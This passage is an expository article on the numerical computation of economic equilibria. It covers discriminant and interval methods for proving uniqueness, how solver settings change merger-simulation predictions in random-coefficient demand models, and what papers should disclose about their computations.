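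The problem returns when a researcher predicts the effect of a policy. Blevins and Jeong added an entry subsidy to 10,000 games with several equilibria. Of these games, 86 per cent still had several equilibria with a subsidy of 0.25, and 53 per cent with a subsidy of 1. In the games that still had several, the predicted change in how often both firms are active typically differed by about 0.13 between equilibria. Among stable equilibria, that difference almost always vanished, but the predicted change in how often firm 1 is active still differed by about 0.8. A prediction about which firm benefits therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of equilibrium. Blevins and Jeong caution that stable equilibria may not agree on market-wide totals when the firms differ.

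A subsidy that makes entry costs fully recoverable meets the main requirement of the second theorem. Among the games where this requires a positive subsidy, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium in 61 per cent once the subsidy is in place, and the search found only one in 78 per cent.

### One test point per region

For polynomial models, a finite number of test points can prove a result for every parameter value, if there is one point in each region where the number of solutions is constant. For the earlier game with payoffs $-x^4 + bx^2 - xz$ and $-z^2 - xz$, elimination reduced the first-order conditions to

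$$8x^3 - (4b+1)\,x = 0.$$

The number of real solutions can change only where two solutions meet. A polynomial's discriminant, a formula in its coefficients, is zero exactly when the polynomial has a repeated root. Here the discriminant is $32(4b+1)^3$, which is zero only at $b = -1/4$, so the number of solutions is constant on each side of that value. There is one solution at $b = -1$ and there are three at $b = -0.1$, so there is one for every $b$ below $-1/4$ and three for every $b$ above it.

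Li and Wang (2013), in *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification*, extend this to models with several unknowns, several parameters and inequalities. Their method has four main steps:

1. Eliminate unknowns until one polynomial in one unknown determines the rest.
2. Compute a border polynomial in the parameters. It is zero wherever a solution can escape to infinity, meet another solution or violate an inequality, such as a price falling below zero.
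3. Choose one sample point in each region into which the zeros of the border polynomial divide the parameter space.
4. Count the solutions at each sample point with exact arithmetic.

The count at a sample point then holds throughout its region. Parameter values exactly on a border need separate treatment.

Li and Wang apply the method to an arms race between two countries, each with a private cost of building weapons that is uniform between 0 and 1. If only one country arms, it gains $m$ and the other loses $\ell$. Before deciding whether to arm, each country sends the other a conciliatory or an aggressive message. A strategy consists of three cutoff costs. Baliga and Sjöström, the economists who introduced the game, had found two equilibria in such strategies for small $m$ and left open whether there were others. Li and Wang show that with uniform costs, $\ell$ above 1 and small enough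 $m$, there are exactly two.

For $\ell$ below 1, some parameter values give three equilibria, but the region is narrow. At $m = 0.0625$, Li and Wang's formula gives three equilibria only for $\ell$ between 0.983 and 1. A grid with steps of 0.05 in $\ell$ would miss this interval, because the closest grid points are 0.95, which is outside it, and 1, which is on its border.

The second example is an economy in which two consumers trade two goods, and each starts with up to 10 units of one of them. The border polynomial has degree 25 and 249 terms, but the final answer is a single inequality of degree four. If both consumers start with the same amount, the economy has three equilibria only when that amount exceeds a threshold between 9.8 and 9.9.

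*Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021) also uses one sample point per region to prove that a Cournot game has a single equilibrium with positive output, and that it is locally stable for all positive cost parameters. The paper notes that ordinary rounding makes it hard to tell a real solution from a complex one with a tiny imaginary part, which matters when counting solutions.

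The computation that exact methods need grows quickly with the size of the problem. Sadeghimanesh notes that the number of regions the standard algorithm produces generally grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns and parameters, so the algorithm is impractical beyond a few of them. Li and Wang call low efficiency on large problems a shortcoming of their method. Computation can be a limit even with two firms. *Equilibria and their stability in an asymmetric duopoly model of Kopel* (2023) derives exact conditions for the number of equilibria in a two-firm model, but its conditions for the number of stable equilibria are incomplete when the firms adjust at different speeds, because describing the regions required too much computation.

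A compromise that takes less computation is to find all the solutions at each point of a grid by following every path. *Multistationarity in the space of total concentrations* (2018) does this for a chemical network at a million grid points in three parameters. If the path tracking is reliable, this method finds every solution at the grid points, but it can still miss solutions that exist only at parameter values between them.

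### Parameters entered as intervals

Interval tests also work for equations that are not polynomials, such as those of the entry game. One such test, the Krawczyk test, proves that a box of strategies contains exactly one solution. A parameter can be an interval instead of a number, and the conclusion then holds for every value in the interval. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) states this in general form.

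Take the entry game with $a_1 = 3+t$, $a_2 = 3-t$ and $d = 6$, in which $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ and the equation is $f(p) = p - L(6p - 3 + t) = 0$. Let $t$ be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and test the interval $X = [0.4, 0.6]$ with midpoint $0.5$ and $A = -2$. The test computes

$$K(X) = 0.5 + 2f(0.5) + \big(1 + 2f'(X)\big)(X - 0.5).$$

For every $t$ from −0.1 to 0.1, $2f(0.5)$ lies within 0.050 of zero, and $1 + 2f'(X)$ lies between 0 and 0.34, so the last term of $K(X)$ lies within 0.034 of zero. $K(X)$ is therefore inside $[0.416, 0.584]$, which is inside $X$, so the game has exactly one equilibrium with $p_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 for each of these $t$. Similar bounds for the other values of $p_1$ prove that it has exactly two more equilibria.

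Intervals can also correct the error of the grid that wrongly reported uniqueness. Let $t$ lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Since $L(6p-3+t)$ rises with both $p$ and $t$, every equilibrium has $p_1$ of at least $L(-2.5) = 0.076$. Substituting this bound for $p$ raises it to $L(6 \times 0.076 - 2.5) = 0.115$, and after twenty rounds it is 0.948. Above that value the right-hand side has a slope of at most 0.3, so the equation has only one solution. This one calculation proves uniqueness for the whole interval, and by symmetry for $t$ from −1.5 to −0.5. For $t$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the bounds on $p_1$ stop at 0.036 and 0.964, which does not prove uniqueness. The researcher must split this interval and check the smaller pieces, and will then find the three equilibria.

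When there are several unknowns and parameters, the program can run the earlier box search over strategies and parameters together. *Symmetric Central Configurations in the Concave 4-Body Problem* (2025) uses a box search for a problem about four bodies attracting each other by gravity.

Folds limit this method, as they limit the box search at a single parameter value. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), which describes a software package for such calculations, notes that the interval version of Newton's method gives no information if the range of possible Jacobians contains a singular matrix. Any parameter box that contains a fold has this problem, however small the box is. In the example, splitting the boxes around $t = \pm 0.415$ makes them narrower but never decides them. A proof can therefore cover a whole range without gaps only if the range contains no fold.

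The other limit is the number of boxes. The model that Blevins and Jeong searched has eight unknown values and six parameters, so halving a box along all 14 dimensions produces 16,384 smaller ones.

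## What should a paper report about a numerical equilibrium?

Proofs that cover a whole range of parameter values work only for small models, so readers have to judge most computed equilibria from the researcher's description of the computation. That description matters because the choice of solver and settings can change the results, as it did for the predicted effects of a merger in a dispute about models of consumer demand.

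### Merger predictions that depend on the solver

The dispute concerns a demand model that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published in 1995. As in the logit model, each consumer buys one product or nothing, but consumers differ in how much they care about price and other features. A program estimates these differences with two nested loops. The outer loop searches for the parameter values that minimise an objective, which measures how badly the model fits the data. For each trial set of parameters, the inner loop solves a fixed-point equation to find the average appeal of each product that makes the predicted market shares match the observed ones.

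Economists then use the estimates to simulate mergers. They infer each product's unit cost from the first-order conditions at the observed prices, assign the merging firms' products to a single owner, and compute the new prices.

Knittel and Metaxoglou (2014), in *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Demand Models*, estimated the model on two well-known data sets, one for cars and one for breakfast cereals. They combined 11 algorithms, 50 sets of starting values and two tolerances for the inner loop, which made 1,100 runs for each data set. They then used the estimates from the tight-tolerance runs to simulate a merger of General Motors and Chrysler. The predicted gain in profits ranged from $485 million to $2,548 million, even after they dropped the lowest 10 per cent and the highest 5 per cent of the results.

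Some runs had stopped at points that were not minima of the objective. But seven points in the car data passed their tests for a local minimum, and these also led to very different predictions:

| Objective (lower is better) | Gain in profits ($ million) | Loss to consumers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 157.79 | 2,658 | 5,093 |
| 167.63 | 1,697 | 2,739 |
| 204.56 | 668 | 1,926 |
| 211.36 | 1,427 | 3,550 |
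| 218.56 | 568 | 1,977 |
| 226.59 | 1,080 | 2,731 |
| 248.14 | 3,729 | 7,369 |

The fourth and fifth points fit the data almost equally well, but the predicted gain in profits is 2.5 times as large at one as at the other. Knittel and Metaxoglou point out that a slightly different sample could change which of the two fits better.

Standard errors do not reveal this problem, because they usually measure only the uncertainty from limited data. For example, the price elasticity of the best-selling car (the percentage change in its sales when its price rises by 1 per cent) had a standard deviation of 0.27 from sampling error and 0.53 from the choice of algorithm and starting values. For a car with median sales, the two standard deviations were about the same.

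### Three starting points for one merger

In these simulations, Knittel and Metaxoglou approximated the prices after the merger with a formula, so the differences came entirely from the demand estimates. In an earlier conference draft, *In Search of the Truth* (2011), they solved the pricing game itself for a merger of Kellogg's and General Mills. They held the demand estimates fixed and started the solver from three sets of prices. With one of the best-fitting sets of estimates, predicted annual industry profits were:

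| Starting prices | Profits after the merger ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Prices before the merger | 3,539 |
| Approximate prices after the merger | 1,441 |
| Unit costs | 266 |

The solver's tolerance was $10^{-16}$, so stopping too early is an unlikely explanation. For many products, the computed price was so high that almost nobody would buy. The slope of profit is close to zero at such prices, as in the earlier example of a single seller with a price of 30, and a solver can stop there as if it had found a solution. Knittel and Metaxoglou checked the second-order conditions for one firm in one market and found that these conditions failed, so they do not describe the three outcomes as multiple equilibria.

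This evidence is preliminary because the check covered only one firm. The abstract of the published version, *Challenges in Merger Simulation Analysis* (2011), mentions only the differences caused by the demand estimates. The starting prices made little difference in the car data.

The draft also cites a theorem by Allon, Federgruen and Pierson for firms that sell one product each. If no firm has more than 50 per cent of the potential market in any group of consumers, an equilibrium exists, and the equilibria are exactly the solutions of the first-order conditions. If no firm has more than 30 per cent, the equilibrium is unique. The cereal makers each sell many products, so the theorem does not cover them, and a researcher has to check each solution for profitable deviations.

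### Loose tolerances

Dubé, Fox and Su (2012), in *Improving the Numerical Performance of … Demand Estimation*, trace some of the trouble to the inner loop. Researchers are tempted to stop it early, because it may need hundreds or thousands of rounds for each trial set of parameters. If the inner loop is a contraction with factor $L$, and the last round changed the values by at most $\varepsilon$, the remaining error can be as large as

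$$\frac{L}{1-L}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $L = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, this is about 0.01. The error carries over to the objective and its slope, so the outer loop may never meet its stopping rule. If a researcher then loosens the outer tolerance too, the program reports success at a point that is not a minimum.

Dubé and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true average price elasticity, and on the cereal data. The loose runs used tolerances of $10^{-4}$ for the inner loop and $10^{-2}$ for the outer loop; the tight runs used $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-6}$.

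| Data | Settings | Runs that reported convergence | Average elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (true value −5.68) | loose | 54% | −7.49 |
| Simulated | tight | 95% | −5.77 |
| Cereals | loose | 76% | −3.69 |
| Cereals | tight | 100% | −7.43 |

The difference matters for policy, because economists infer profit margins from elasticities. For a firm with one product, the profit-maximizing margin as a share of the price is one divided by the size of the elasticity. This gives 27 per cent for an elasticity of −3.69 and 13 per cent for −7.43.

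The loose runs on the cereal data used 50 different starting points, and their elasticities had a standard deviation of only 0.07. A researcher could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation. A different algorithm, the simplex method, also reported convergence from all 50 starting points with a tight inner tolerance and gave an average elasticity of −3.84, but none of its runs had reached the minimum.

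### How much of the problem good practice removes

Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, repeated Knittel and Metaxoglou's experiment with 50 random starting points and several algorithms. They reproduced some of the scattered estimates when they used very loose outer tolerances. Knittel and Metaxoglou had tightened the inner loop in half of their runs, but their outer search stopped when the parameters and the objective changed by less than 0.001.

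With tighter outer tolerances, all the scatter in the cereal estimates disappeared. The scatter in the car estimates disappeared when Conlon and Gortmaker also replaced Knittel and Metaxoglou's 50 random draws, which approximate the model's average over many kinds of consumers, with a more accurate integration rule. Brunner, Heiss and colleagues (2017) likewise found, in *Reliable Estimation of Random Coefficient Logit Demand Models*, that simulation error contributes substantially to the instability in the car data.

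In Conlon and Gortmaker's simulated examples, more than 99 per cent of runs with derivative-based algorithms reached a local minimum. They caution that these examples were simple enough to run thousands of times, so runs on larger models may be less reliable. Even so, their replication shows that most of the disagreement in these two data sets came from numerical error that a careful researcher could have avoided.

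Their reply concerns the demand estimates and leaves open whether the pricing game after a merger has exactly one equilibrium. Conlon and Gortmaker say that existence and uniqueness are beyond the scope of their article, but they do improve the computation of prices. In their simulations, the usual fixed-point iteration failed to find a solution 1 to 5 per cent of the time, while Morrow and Skerlos's version found one reliably and was 3 to 12 times as fast as Newton-type methods.

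### Checks that a reader can ask for

Each of the following checks can expose a particular kind of error:

| Check | What it rules out if the answer stays the same | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter tolerance | The solver stopped too early | Another equilibrium, or a solution that is not a best response |
| Finer grid or more draws | The grid or the draws caused the result | An error in the equations |
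| Second solver of a different kind | One solver's rule caused the result | Equilibria that neither solver can reach |
| Other starting points | Another solution attracts many starts | Solutions that attract few starts |
| Special case with a known answer | Errors in the parts of the program that the case uses | Errors in the other parts |
| Parameters varied together | The result holds only near the baseline values | Exceptions between the tested values |

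**Tighter tolerance.** The researcher should tighten every tolerance in the program, because a loose tolerance in one loop can make the others inaccurate. But if a tolerance is too tight, the program may never stop, because ordinary computer arithmetic cannot detect relative differences much below $10^{-16}$. Conlon and Gortmaker recommend a tolerance between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-12}$ for the inner loop.

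A paper should report whether its results change under a finer approximation, because a tight tolerance does not correct a coarse one. With 50 simulated consumers, a program can solve the model to 14 digits and still be wrong about the population. The error from random draws shrinks with the square root of their number, so each extra correct digit takes 100 times as many draws. Conlon and Gortmaker suggest computing the market shares once, at the final estimates, with many more points than would be practical during estimation, and comparing the results. In an auction, the equivalent check is to halve the spacing of the bids and see whether the bid functions change.

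A paper that checks its equilibrium with a second solver should use one that works differently from the first. For example, Newton's method is a better check on best-response iteration than a damped version of the same iteration, because the damped version is likely to miss the same equilibria.

**Special case.** Researchers can test a merger simulation by solving the game with the ownership unchanged. This should return the observed prices, because the unit costs were inferred from them. The solver has to start from other prices, since it would pass immediately if it started at the observed ones. In the entry game, setting $d = 0$ gives the known answer $p_i = L(a_i)$, but this is a weak test because the firms no longer affect each other.

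A paper should report which parameters it varied together, because changing one at a time, as many papers do, can miss games with several equilibria. Suppose the baseline for the entry game is $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ and $d = 3$. The researcher tries −2.5, −1.25, 0, 1.25 and 2.5 for the two firms' common value of $a$, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for $d$. Changing one parameter while keeping the other at its baseline gives nine games, each with a single equilibrium. Two of the 25 combinations have three equilibria. One of these is $a = 2.5$ with $d = 5$, where the equilibria are (0.5, 0.5), (0.855, 0.145) and (0.145, 0.855).

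### How to word a claim of uniqueness

"The equilibrium is unique" can refer to a theorem or to a single run of a program. The wording should tell the reader which it is. These examples use games from earlier sections, except for the search in the fourth row, which is hypothetical:

| Support | Wording that it justifies |
|---|---|
| Theorem | "The entry game has exactly one equilibrium for every $d$ between 0 and 4." |
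| Certificate | "Interval arithmetic proves that there is exactly one equilibrium for every $t$ from 0.5 to 1.5." |
| All solutions of a polynomial system | "We followed all 600 paths without a failure and found two equilibria without randomisation." |
| Multi-start search | "Newton's method from 5,000 random starting points found one equilibrium." |
| One run | "The program found an equilibrium." |
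| No check | "We assume that the equilibrium is unique." |

A certificate is a proof, but only for the numerical range that the researcher entered, and only if the program is correct. Path tracking can lose a path, so a paper that uses the polynomial method should mention failures. For the multi-start search, the paper can use the rule of three to add that a second equilibrium that attracts more than 0.06 per cent of such starting points would probably have appeared.

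The last wording accurately describes much published work. Knittel and Metaxoglou note that the papers they know of that simulate prices with this demand model, including the original 1995 paper, assume that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

A paper should also state the scope of its uniqueness claim. "Unique" may mean unique among symmetric equilibria, or among equilibria in which nobody randomises. The claim may cover one set of parameter values, the points of a grid, or every value in a range. If a search found one equilibrium at each of 1,000 parameter values, the paper should report that rather than "the equilibrium is unique", which could still be false.

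Two papers discussed earlier are good models of how to separate proofs from numerical findings. In their numerical work, Blevins and Jeong define "unique" to mean that their search found only one equilibrium, and they state their theorems separately. They keep the distinction in their abstract, where they write that "uniqueness is the norm in our broad search". Besanko and colleagues, in their study of learning and forgetting, call the statements they proved "propositions" and those they found numerically "results".

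### What to disclose

Authors have often left out the details that a reader needs for these checks. Knittel and Metaxoglou examined 22 papers from leading journals that used this kind of demand model. They counted how many discussed each numerical choice or check:

| Detail | Papers out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Number of draws for computing market shares | 9 |
| Optimisation algorithm | 6 |
| Starting values | 3 |
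| Whether there were several optima | 2 |
| Settings of the inner loop | 0 |
| Check of the first-order conditions | 0 |
| Check of the second-order conditions | 0 |

They recommend reporting all of these, along with the number of runs that converged and the effect of any other optima on the economic conclusions. For a computed equilibrium, a similar list would contain:

- **The equations as the program solves them.** Two versions with the same solutions can behave very differently, as the two pricing equations for the single seller did.
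- **The parameter ranges and the reasons for them.** A wide range that includes many easy games can make multiple equilibria look rare.
- **The solver, its version and every tolerance.** The residual at the reported solution and the largest gain from deviating are also useful, because they do not depend on the solver's own stopping rule.
- **The starting points.** The reader needs their number, how the researcher chose them and how many led to each solution.
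- **The failed runs.** In the cereal data, only 240 of Knittel and Metaxoglou's 550 runs with the tight inner tolerance remained after they removed failures and unusable results.
- **The rule for telling solutions apart.** In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 2.005$ and $d = 4.01$, the three equilibria have $p_1$ equal to 0.457, 0.5 and 0.543. Suppose a program treats a new solution as a repeat if it lies within 0.05 of one already on its list. It counts one equilibrium if it finds the middle one first, and two if it finds either of the others first.
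- **The selection rule.** If there are several equilibria, the researcher should say which one the results use and why, and how the conclusions change with the others.
- **The code and the random seeds.** A seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, so anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the same search.

Most of this fits in an appendix. Blevins and Jeong also provide complete replication code online. The parameter values in their search come from a Halton sequence, which is deterministic in its basic form, so the sequence identifies them.

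### Journal rules and reproducibility

Some journals now require part of this disclosure. The American Economic Association requires accepted papers to come with the data, programs and other details needed to repeat the computations. The rule covers simulations as well as work with data, and since 2019 the association's data editor has checked the material before final acceptance.

Studies of reproducibility suggest that such rules help. In *Is Economics Research Replicable?* (2015), Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 papers from 13 journals and succeeded with 22 without contacting the authors. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 500 articles from one journal, before and after it introduced a disclosure policy in 2019. Before the policy, only 12 per cent of articles came with replication material, and reviewers could reproduce 55 per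 cent of those. Under the policy, reviewers could fully or largely reproduce more than 95 per cent of the articles for which they had the data, software and hardware, or 68 per cent if articles with inaccessible data or other obstacles counted as failures.

Conlon and Gortmaker could easily replicate a well-known cereal demand example by Nevo because the data and the original settings were public. But for the 1995 car study, they took the data from another paper's replication files and had to choose some missing settings themselves. Their estimates were broadly similar to the original ones.

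Reproducing a result does not show that it is correct. If a program always starts from equal probabilities for both firms, everyone who runs it will miss the same asymmetric equilibria. Public code is more useful when other researchers change its settings. By doing this, Dubé and colleagues found that the estimates published with the cereal example were not at a minimum of the objective, because the outer tolerance was too loose.

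### Can a numerical finding be a theoretical result?

Kenneth Judd, one of the economists behind the all-solutions method for pricing games, argued in *Computational economics and economic theory: Substitutes or complements?* (1997) that a theory can be studied without proving theorems about it. A theorist often has to simplify a model until a proof is possible, and the simplification can introduce a larger error than a good computation would. An approximate computation also covers many more cases than the exact theorem, which holds only for a few special ones. Judd also proposed testing a conjecture at randomly drawn parameter values, so that researchers can say how common exceptions can be.

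Blevins and Jeong's results support part of this argument, since their search found a single equilibrium in many games that their theorems do not cover.

The main objection to a numerical finding is that a finite number of examples doesn't prove a general statement, so other theorists cannot safely use the finding as a step in a proof. A statement about how common the exceptions are depends on the sampled region. A computation may also fail to explain its result. In the symmetric entry game, the solutions at four values of $d$ suggested that firms enter less often as $d$ rises, but only the short proof explained why.

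The objection is much weaker when the claim is that something can happen. One game with three equilibria disproves the statement that all games of its kind have only one, and an interval test can turn the computed example into a proof. It is harder to establish that something always happens. A search can support such a claim and suggest what to prove, as in the four-player experiment that Turocy describes.
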